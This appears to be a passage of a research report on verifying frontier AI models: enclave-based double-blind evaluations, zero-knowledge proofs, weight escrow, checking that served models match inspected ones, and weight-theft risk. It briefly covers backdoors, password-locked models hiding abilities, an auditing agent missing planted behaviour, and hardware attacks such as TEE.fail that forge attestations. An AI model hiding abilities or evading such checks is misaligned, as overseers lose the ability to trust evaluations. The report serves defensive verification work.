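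|---|---|---|
| Verifier review, then publication | All of them, after a delay | Attackers also get the model, and nobody can recall it |
| Publication once open rivals match its dangerous abilities | All of them, after a longer delay | Users have an older model |
| Access for vetted researchers | Much of the lost research | Competition, national independence and concentrated power |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Lost research and the inability to adapt the model | Users still depend on the developer |
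| Early access for defenders | Lost defensive uses | Everyone else waits |

Casper and colleagues also discuss splitting a model, so that users download some of its layers and the developer keeps the rest on a server. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and nobody has established how much of a large model a developer would need to hide.

Thinking Machines has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. A verifier with confidential access could provide some of it by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would and comparing the fine-tuned version with the best models already available for download. The developer would still need to agree beforehand to stop the release if the results were bad.

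## Inspection and escrow without handing over a usable copy

To fine-tune an unreleased model as an attacker would, a verifier needs a program that can access the weights, but the developer may refuse to hand over a copy. The verifier may also be unwilling to show the developer its test questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, in every earlier evaluation one side had to risk exposing its secrets. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops privacy software, and PySyft is its main product.

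Its approach follows structured transparency, a five-part framework from 2020 for letting people use information only for an agreed purpose. In a model test, input privacy keeps the weights and questions hidden, and output privacy keeps the results from revealing them. Input verification shows that the data are genuine, output verification shows that the agreed calculation produced the result, and flow governance determines who can change the rules.

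### A test inside a secure enclave

OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* explains how the hardware works. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and nobody should be able to extract it without breaking the chip. Outsiders can encrypt data so that only this chip can decrypt it. The chip also encrypts what it writes to memory, so the machine's administrator can't read it. It can also compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it is running and sign that hash to produce an attestation.

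Suppose a government institute has 500 secret questions about pathogens and a developer has an unreleased model. Under the procedures in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) and in Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, a test would go roughly like this:

1. The institute writes a test program, using an invented model and invented questions in the same format as the real ones.
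2. Either party rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software on it. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party sends the chip a fresh random number and gets back an attestation. It checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches the agreed software, and that the reply includes the random number, which rules out an old attestation.
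4. Both parties read the test program and sign their approval.
5. The developer encrypts the weights, the institute encrypts the questions, and both send them to the enclave, which decrypts them internally.
6. The program runs and sends the agreed result to the agreed recipient. The enclave then erases the data and shuts down.

The limit on output matters as much as the encryption, because a program that could send out anything could send out the weights. A score out of 500 carries about nine bits of information. If the program instead returns 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it releases at most

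500 × 1,000 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 8.3 million bits

or about one megabyte, which is less than a millionth of a 2.8-terabyte file of weights. Activations take up far more space. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations in each, at two bytes apiece, produces two megabytes per token, or a terabyte over the same 500,000 tokens. A developer could therefore release full transcripts with little danger to its weights, but it would probably want the program to analyse activations inside the enclave and release only a summary.

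### What the pilots ran

In 2024, OpenMined tried the procedure with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection, on Microsoft's cloud. Trask and colleagues report that the exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing and approving the program. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer of a closed model would want to hide.

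Nothing in that pilot was secret, but a second pilot two years later used real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside enclaves. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own. OpenMined reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

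This is good evidence that a leading company's lawyers and security staff can accept the method. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, since Flash-Lite is the lightest model in its family and Google has not disclosed its size. The enclaves also ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators were hiding their questions from the company that physically controlled the machines.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) aims to let people outside the test verify its result as well. An auditor runs a safety benchmark in an enclave, and anyone can later use the attestation to check which model and test produced the score. The prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published, so it tested the procedure without putting confidential weights at risk.

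GPU enclaves seem to add little computing overhead, with Trask and colleagues citing a performance loss of under 5%. Developing the software has been expensive. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves and frontier evaluations. NIST is working with OpenMined to test whether PySyft can meet the needs of both developers and evaluators.

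### Where enclaves fall short

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware company behind its signature, a dependence that *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. If a manufacturer kept copies of its chips' keys, or a government forced it to certify a false key, an ordinary computer could pass for an enclave.

Attackers have also obtained such keys without the manufacturer's help. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For under $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, and these repetitions helped them recover the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. With those keys, they could forge evidence that a program was running on a protected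 Nvidia GPU. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys from software running inside the enclave, but not AMD's own attestation key. Two other attacks published that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, used similar devices on an older type of memory. StackWarp, which German researchers published in January 2026, attacked AMD's enclaves using only software.

Manufacturers can often patch software flaws, but Intel and AMD do not promise to protect a machine from someone who can attach equipment to its memory. The main concern is therefore an attack by whoever hosts the enclave. A developer has good reason to insist on hosting, because a successful attack by the evaluator would expose the weights, which cannot be recalled, whereas one by the developer would expose the evaluator's questions, which can be replaced at some expense. If both sides have secrets they cannot risk losing, they would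 need to guard the machine together, as proposals for jointly controlled data centres suggest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that current AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

Large models carry a further risk because they run across many GPUs, which must constantly pass data to each other. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of this traffic could reveal details of the system. The first pilot could not test this because it used GPT-2, which fits on one GPU.

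Even a perfectly secure enclave is awkward for research, because an evaluator usually chooses the next experiment after seeing the last result. In the 2024 pilot, people spent almost 27 minutes agreeing on one simple program. At that rate, 100 revisions would take about 45 hours of meetings. The developer could approve a more flexible program that accepts any prompt and returns text, but the evaluator would then have little more than query access with better secrecy. If the program can also fine-tune the model and run the evaluator's own analysis code, the developer has more code to check for hidden ways to leak the weights.

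### Proofs that do not rely on hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess, and the chance of being right every time would be about one in a million (1/2²⁰). After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

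The developer of an AI model can put the proof in a file that anyone can check later. The developer first publishes a hash of the weights. Software then turns the model's arithmetic into a list of equations, and the developer computes a proof that weights with that hash satisfy all the equations for a given input and output. A false claim would fail the check unless the developer could break the underlying cryptography.

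South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used zero-knowledge proofs to certify benchmark scores. A small image classifier with 19,800 parameters needed 3.1 seconds per proof. A tiny language model with 250,000 parameters needed about 46 minutes and a 219-gigabyte proving key file, though checking the proof took under three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token, so an answer of 100 tokens would take about 77 hours on one machine. A developer can spread the work over many machines, or answer immediately and supply the proof later, but South and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot yet handle leading models.

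*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZKAudit, which also covers training. The developer publishes hashes of its data and final weights, with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data or weights, and the developer returns the result with another proof. The researchers tested this on MobileNet v2, an image classifier small enough for a phone, and on a small film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took 26 to 328 seconds, depending on the settings.

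One audit asked whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film, by estimating the film's rank from a random sample. To keep the error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the auditor needs

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. At 90% confidence, this gives 600 samples for an error of 5% and 14,979 for an error of 1%. The two versions cost $0.42 and $10.59, so making the estimate five times as precise cost about 25 times as much. Checking a set of 1,020 flower photographs for copyrighted images cost $108. An audit of how the recommender would have behaved under different conditions cost $8,456, because it required proofs of two complete training runs.

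ZKAudit could give a verifier who suspects a backdoor invisible in the weights some of the evidence it needs about training. It could not show that the data were harmless, since a developer can train honestly on poisoned examples. It also reveals the model's architecture.

Later systems are much faster. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their zkLLM system could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci still considered such proofs computationally impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

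Another obstacle is that the developer sees the test questions, because it has to run the model to produce the proof. If the evaluator reveals the questions only after the developer has published the hash of its weights, the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them, but the evaluator still cannot safely reuse them. Other cryptographic methods can hide both sides' data by calculating on them in encrypted or divided form, at an even higher cost. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training a network of only eight layers this way could require five petabytes of communication and $450,000 in network fees.

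A less demanding approach is to give people weights in a disguised form that still runs. TaylorMLP does this by replacing some weights with the coefficients of mathematical approximations, which makes the model up to eight times slower. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) recovered the original weights from a single disguised copy.

### Escrow and split keys

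Enclaves and proofs help when both sides want to run a test now. Escrow keeps a model available in case the developer later deletes it or no longer wants to cooperate. Investigators of an incident like the Hugging Face break-in could open the deposit and query the model involved.

Weight escrow is named after software escrow but carries different risks. Source-code escrow protects a customer who already uses the program, and if the escrow agent releases the code too early, the supplier mainly loses a trade secret. Releasing weights too early could give dangerous abilities to people who never had them. The agent can also check source code by compiling it, but cannot tell whether an encrypted wethe file contains a model or random numbers. The developer could address this by encrypting the weights inside an enclave that tests them first and attests to the result. The parties would still have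 to show separately that the tested model was the one in use.

Suppose a developer encrypts its weights with a key K, leaves the encrypted file with a storage company, and divides the key among five holders so that any three can restore it. The holders might be the developer, its national safety institute, a foreign institute, a private evaluator and an escrow firm. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. The developer picks two random numbers, a and b, and gives holder number x the value of

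f(x) = K + ax + bx²

with all arithmetic done modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. A real key would have dozens of digits, but K = 42, a = 7, b = 3 and the prime 101 show how it works. The five shares are 52, 68, 90, 17 and 51. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so holders 1, 2 and 3 can combine their shares to calculate

K = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 156 − 204 + 90 = 42

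Holders 1 and 2 alone learn nothing about K, because each possible third share would give a different key and all 101 keys are equally likely.

Any three of the five holders can open the deposit without the others' consent, and it also takes three to block a release. Four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the developer. If the developer wants a veto, it must add a second lock that only it can open, but it could then defeat an investigation by refusing to open it. If three holders are subject to the same government, that government may be able to compel all three, in which case dividing access among five holders gives no protection against it.

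The threshold also determines how well the arrangement withstands theft and loss. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of having its share stolen and a 5% chance of losing it.

| Shares needed | Refusals needed to block | Chance that thieves get the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

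These figures are too optimistic if the holders use the same software or cloud provider, because one flaw could then expose several shares at once.

Three dishonest holders could restore the key without leaving a trace, so the storage company must also guard the encrypted file and record every attempt to copy it. If the holders discover that one or two shares have leaked, they can issue new shares and destroy the old ones. Once someone has both the file and the key, new shares are useless, and the developer can only treat the model as published, warn the people it might endanger and take the culprits to court.

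It is safer if the holders never assemble the key outside an enclave. OpenMined proposed to the US government that a model be loaded into an enclave and that each use require approval from two of three bodies, namely the company, a regulator and an ethics committee. The regulator and the committee could then authorise a test over the company's objection without getting a copy of the weights. However, anyone who broke the enclave's security would bypass all three.

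### The objection from the key-escrow debate

The US government promoted key escrow in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls while two federal agencies each held part of the key. When police again asked for access to encrypted messages in the 2010s, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued against it in *Keys Under Doormats*. They warned that a store of keys would attract the most capable attackers and that access systems add complexity, which creates new flaws. They also argued that keeping the keys would undo forward secrecy, the practice of deleting keys after use so that a later theft cannot expose old messages, and that if one government could demand access, others would too.

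Supporters of access replied that companies already protect equally valuable secrets. In 2018, Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed that phone makers guard the keys for unlocking phones the same way they guard the keys that sign their software updates. Critics answered that companies seldom use their signing keys, but would have to use the unlocking keys for thousands of police requests, each of which could go wrong.

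Weight escrow avoids some of these problems. It covers a few files, not billions of phones, and forward secrecy is irrelevant because the developer stores the weights for years anyway. The developer's own copy is already a target for theft, and escrow adds to that risk. The objections about complexity and rival governments still apply, but they seem manageable if the holders open the deposit only once or twice in a decade, after a serious incident. Opening it for every routine evaluation would create much the same problems as the police system that the critics feared.

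### Which examinations each method allows

After the holders open a deposit, which tests are possible depends on whether the weights go to an evaluator or into an enclave. The table compares enclaves with zero-knowledge proofs for the kinds of examination that were useful in experiments on weight access.

| Examination | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring answers to fixed questions | Yes | Yes for small models, but the developer sees the questions |
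| Choosing new prompts after seeing the answers | Yes, if the program accepts any prompt | Very slow, with a new proof for every token |
| Adding noise to the weights | Yes, with an approved program | Possible in principle |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, with an approved program | Shown for small classifiers and recommenders |
| Reading or changing activations | Yes, but the developer may allow out only summaries | Possible in principle |
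| Checking how the developer trained the model | Only if the training ran in an enclave | Shown for small classifiers and recommenders |

Some of the most useful tests for hidden abilities are well suited to an enclave. A short program can add noise to the weights in steps and report the scores, or fine-tune the model on a few examples and test it again. The developer could approve either program once and reuse it for later models. A search for an unknown flaw is harder to specify in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could carry out the evaluation. It could choose its own experiments inside an enclave and release only a verdict. The AI agent in AuditBench worked similarly but often missed the planted behaviour, so a clean verdict from such a system would not yet be strong evidence that a model has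 no hidden flaw.

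## Proving that the inspected model is the model in use

Carefully evaluating a model is of little use if the developer's customers are using a different one. A verifier needs to know whether the weights it inspected are the ones used to serve customers, whether those weights came from the training the developer described, and whether the developer has other models it hasn't mentioned. The third check is needed because a developer could be honest about its product and its training and still conceal a stronger model.

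Publishing the weights does not fully settle these questions. Anyone can download the file, but a customer who uses the model through a company's website can't see which file is running there, and the download does not include the training records. A developer can also publish one model and keep a better one private. OpenAI did so openly in 2025, when it released gpt-oss and kept the more capable o3 closed, but another developer could do it secretly.

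### Committing to a file

The hash of a file is often only 256 bits long, and it changes completely if even one weight changes. With a good hash function, nobody can find two files that share a hash. A developer can give a verifier the hash of its weights before an evaluation, which reveals nothing useful about the weights. When the verifier later gets access to a file, it computes that file's hash and compares the two to check whether the developer has altered or replaced the file.

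The hash does not show whether the developer's servers use the inspected file. Any change to the file also produces an unrelated hash, even if it barely affects the model's behavior. For example, developers often store each weight with fewer bits (quantization) to make a model cheaper to run. The quantized model behaves almost the same, but its hash does not match the original's. A developer therefore has to commit to the version it will serve, or commit to both versions and let the verifier repeat the conversion.

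### Re-running recorded answers

To connect the committed file with the answers customers receive, the developer can record every prompt and answer. The verifier picks records at random, runs the committed weights on the same prompts and compares the results. Checking is faster than answering because the developer has to generate an answer one token at a time, while the verifier can feed in the whole prompt and answer at once and read the model's scores at every position. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the usual speedup at three to five times.

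Suppose the developer secretly answers 1% of requests with a different model, and the verifier recognises every substitution it checks. The chance that k random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

which is 95% for 300 checks. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses the same formula and points out that the total number of records hardly matters. Three hundred checks work as well on a billion answers as on a million.

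Random checks are unlikely to catch rare substitutions. 300 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding a case if the developer used a different model for one request in 100,000. A secret model that served only a few favoured customers would probably escape notice.

The verifier may also fail to recognise a substitution it checks. If it recognises each one with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.01d)ᵏ.

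| Chance of recognising a substitution | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

False alarms make cheating harder to detect. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an honest developer will get about three flags in 300 checks and the cheating one about six. A single flag then doesn't prove cheating, and the verifier needs many more checks to tell the two developers apart.

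All of this assumes that the records are complete, but a developer could leave out the substituted answers. The verifier can test for this by sending requests as an ordinary customer and checking that they appear in the records, though this would not reveal answers the developer gave only to selected users.

### Why honest answers differ

Missed substitutions and false alarms are a problem because the same model can give slightly different results on the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. A machine that keeps three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down both times, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. An AI chip adds thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software version and often how many requests it is processing together. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava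 and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation that gives 0 on one Nvidia chip, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100.

When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference that small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it always chose the token with the highest score.

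Their own method tolerates small disagreements and measures their size. Ordinary software picks a token by adding a random number to each score and taking the highest total,

zᵢ + T × gᵢ

where zᵢ is the score of token i, gᵢ is the random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed. If the developer shares the seed, the verifier can reproduce them, and any disagreement that remains must come from rounding or from a real change to the system. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, the verifier measured how far the developer's token fell short of its own choice. Rounding usually causes near ties, and a changed model causes larger gaps.

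With 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly distinguished the original model from one whose weights had been cut to four bits. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. When the two sides used different chips, the standard version of the test could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0 on the largest model, which had 30 billion parameters. A completely different model should be detectable from one long answer, so the assumption behind the 300 checks is reasonable for that kind of cheating. To detect a slightly altered model, the verifier has to pool evidence from many answers.

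The developer can also save a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. This method detected four-bit weights from only two tokens, but it proves less, because a developer could produce a text by some other means, run it through the declared model afterwards and save the matching fingerprint. This would take as much computing as answering honestly, so the method is better at deterring a developer who is trying to save money than one who is hiding a model.

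Cankaya tries to remove the tolerance for mismatches. With standard software on Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as the chip type, software versions, weight format, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together stayed the same. The exceptions were certain quantized models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. A developer who records all of these conditions therefore can't attribute a mismatch to an innocent cause.

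The verifier does not need the same chips as the developer. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced every rounding step several types of Nvidia chip would perform when running a model with four billion parameters. The developer would store a hash of one late set of activations for each answer, and the verifier would recompute it. So far, the program handles only models that use all their weights for every token, whereas most leading models use a fraction of them. It also does not cover training or other makers' chips. *EigenAI* (2026) describes the simpler solution of requiring operators and verifiers to use identical GPUs, but a verifier would then have to obtain whatever hardware each developer uses.

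All these methods require the weights, so any customer can check a company that hosts an open model. Under confidential sharing, only the verifier can run these checks, either with its own copy of the weights or on a machine that both sides trust.

### Comparing models through queries alone

A verifier without the developer's records can still compare the inspected model with the public product. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question about two sets of answers. The tester sends the same prompts to both systems many times and counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. The distance between the systems is

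(average matches within set A) + (average matches within set B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B)

If two answers from the same system agree at six positions on average, and answers from different systems agree at four, the distance is 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4. To see whether chance could explain a distance that large, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the distance.

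With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected alterations such as quantization and hidden watermarks 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, and it distinguished Llama models from one another less reliably than it distinguished unrelated models.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Customers of those services were using something other than the published weights, even though anyone could download and inspect them.

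For a closed model, the verifier can collect reference answers from the inspected copy, then buy ordinary access to the product under another name and compare the product's answers with them. The verifier has to give the copy the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and settings as the product, or the test will pick up harmless differences. A developer that recognised the test prompts could send them to the inspected model and all other prompts to a different one.

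Passing the test is weak evidence in any case. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models and found that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones. It warns that passing does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that a later test, which ranks each answer against about 100 from a reference model, could not reliably detect eight-bit weights.

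### Checking how the developer trained the model

A verifier who fears a backdoor will also want to know that the weights came from the declared data. The best-known proposal for checking this is in Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip's built-in software pauses it at random moments and stores a hash of the weights in its memory.
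2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, with the data in order, the settings and full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, collect the hashes and ask for a transcript that explains each one.
4. On an isolated group of machines that both sides trust, they re-run a few segments of the training.

To check a segment, the inspectors start from the saved weights Wᵢ, train for k steps on the listed data and accept the result W′ᵢ₊ₖ if

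‖W′ᵢ₊ₖ − Wᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

where ε allows for rounding. They avoid repeating the entire training, and the raw data never leave the trusted machines.

Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 chips a year at a company with 100,000 chips. That would give them a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run the size of Google's PaLM (2022) within a month of its end. Larger runs use more chips, so catching them requires fewer inspections.

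The scheme assumes that inspectors know about every chip and that nobody can disable the logging without leaving marks. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features. The scheme also assumes that a developer cannot invent a convincing transcript, which Shavit left as an open problem because researchers had already defeated earlier versions of the check. For example, a developer might claim that the recorded weights were the random starting point of a new run. Inspectors can prevent this by requiring developers to produce starting weights from a short seed and a public generator. The developer could also commit to its data before training, before it knows which weights the chips will record. That is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training material during training. In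 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed the detection of faked data and code among the unsolved problems.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) partly addresses this problem with ways to check a developer's list of training data. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so if the developer lists data it never used, weights saved soon after the claimed training should show no such improvement on that data. The developer also commits to its random seed in advance, so it can't choose a convenient one later. These checks caught every attack then known against earlier methods. But a verifier can test the model's memory only on examples it has, so it could detect a few poisoned examples left off the list only by re-running the segment of training that used them.

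Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) wanted similar checks for a commercial purpose. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, they proposed a public trust that would license training data and would need to confirm that developers had used no other data.

### From the stored weights to the product

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the fullest account of how to combine these checks. Verifiers re-run parts of the training to confirm that the declared data produced the final weights, which have a known hash. A secure enclave then attests to the hash of the weights and code used in the evaluation, and the machines that serve customers do the same for the weights and code they run. If all the hashes match, the evaluators tested the model that the developer trained and now sells. In principle, this method comes close to solving the problem, but it depends on the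 enclaves being secure.

The commitment should cover the system prompt, the list of tools, the safety classifiers and the sampling settings, as well as the weights and code. A new system prompt can change how a model behaves, and a model that seemed harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it can run programs. Even with this broader commitment, a hash can show that the web search software is unchanged, but not that the software will find the same pages.

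Updates are harder to handle, because developers often change a model between the outside evaluation and the release. A tamper-evident log could show that the released model descends from the tested one with only a few changes, but a few changes can matter a great deal, as the password-locked models and OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o showed. Limiting the amount of change is therefore a poor substitute for new tests. After each update, the verifier can repeat some of its original tests through the public interface and investigate if the results change.

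### Models the developer has not disclosed

Even a perfect record of one model's path from training to sale doesn't prove that the developer has no other model. To establish that, the verifier has to account for the developer's computers as well as its files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore separates checks on declared work from the search for undeclared work, which involves two separate problems, unexplained activity in known data centres and the existence of hidden ones.

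For known data centres, the verifier can add up the work it has confirmed and compare the total with what the chips could have done. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips, and the verifier can account for 90% of their time over 30 days. The remaining 10% is 300,000 chip-days. Shavit estimates that training PaLM would take about 30,000 chip-days, so the company could have trained ten models of that size in the unaccounted time.

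The sums are also less precise than they look. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that the developer describes as 10²⁵ operations may have used one and a half times as many. An inspector has to work out whether the extra operations were repeated calculations or a second job. Inspectors also learn little from this accounting about a model that the developer trained before the inspections began, because running a finished model for a few users takes far less computing than training it.

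The verifier then depends on other kinds of evidence. METR learned about Anthropic's unreleased models because the company chose to show their test scores. Employees can also report models that a company conceals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests watching for economic or military results that the declared models could not have produced. According to the paper, this would probably work less well for models used in hacking or AI research, where a developer might have the most reason to keep its best model to itself.

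## Safety institutes and international bodies as targets for weight theft

A verifier who fine-tunes a model or re-runs a developer's records needs the weights on some machine, and every extra machine that holds them is another place to steal them from. Thieves don't have to break into the developer's network if an institute with weaker protection has the same file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights. One is to find an additional, less secure copy, which the report warns can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

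A custodian that holds weights from several developers is a more valuable target than any one of them. A single theft from a national institute might yield the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A state that would not risk its best hackers and agents to steal from one company might risk them to steal from the institute.

The limited public evidence on leaked weights suggests that leaks come from recipients. RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. One was Meta's LLaMA-1, which leaked from a gated download. In January 2024, the head of Mistral AI confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models. Neither recipient was a guarded institute, so these cases provide little evidence of how well such an institute would protect weights.

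The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that most attacks by the best-resourced states never become public.

### How custodians add to the risk

Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year, and gives copies to five institutes that each have a 3% chance. The figures are invented for illustration. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

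1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.03)⁵ ≈ 18%

which is more than three times the developer's own risk, even though each institute is safer than the developer.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Developer alone | 5% |
| Developer and one custodian | 8% |
| Developer and five independent custodians | 18% |
| The same, but two percentage points of each body's risk come from one shared event | 10% |
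| Five independent custodians who delete their copies after a month | 6% |
| Five institutes that inspect without custody, adding 0.2% each | 6% |

The shared event might be an attack on a security product that all six bodies use. If each body's own risk stays the same, a shared event lowers the total risk because several thefts would happen together instead of separately. But shared software may well increase each body's risk, since a thief who finds one way in can use it again. If a new hacking tool doubled the risk at all six bodies, and the thefts were otherwise independent, the total risk would be 34%.

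Deleting the copies after a month greatly reduces the calculated risk of theft, but the calculation assumes that thieves are equally likely to strike at any time. Intruders who are already inside an institute's network only have to wait for the file to arrive.

Inspection without custody protects the weights almost as well as having no outside verifier, if the assumed 0.2% is right. Enclaves and split keys aim for a similar result by technical means. Some danger remains even if nobody can copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may learn how the developer's security works, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators can also remember training techniques and leak them. Casper and colleagues argue that the developer's own employees may be the greater risk for such leaks, because competitors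 regularly try to hire them.

When several developers share a custodian, one theft could take all their models. If six developers each stored one model with a separate custodian, and each custodian had a 3% annual risk of theft, they could expect to lose 0.18 models a year between them. If all six used the same custodian at the same risk, the expected loss would be unchanged, but they would have a 3% chance each year of losing all six models together. The risk would probably exceed 3%, because six models would attract more determined thieves than one.

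### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five levels of protection based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
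| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
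| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

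A verifier's collection of leading models could plausibly be worth one of those few top-priority operations, so the verifier may need SL5 even when SL4 would be enough for each developer separately.

A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the security levels developers had reached were not public, and that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. Anthropic has been more specific than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its ASL-3 standard, which is meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers threats including criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state hacking, which makes it close to SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against targeted attacks by states.

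The ASL-3 standard also made an exception for sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. A critic argued that this exempted many employees of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. An Anthropic employee replied that he considered the company protected against people who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. Whoever was right, a developer that rents its computers already depends on other companies to guard its weights, and sharing them with an institute would add another organisation to that group.

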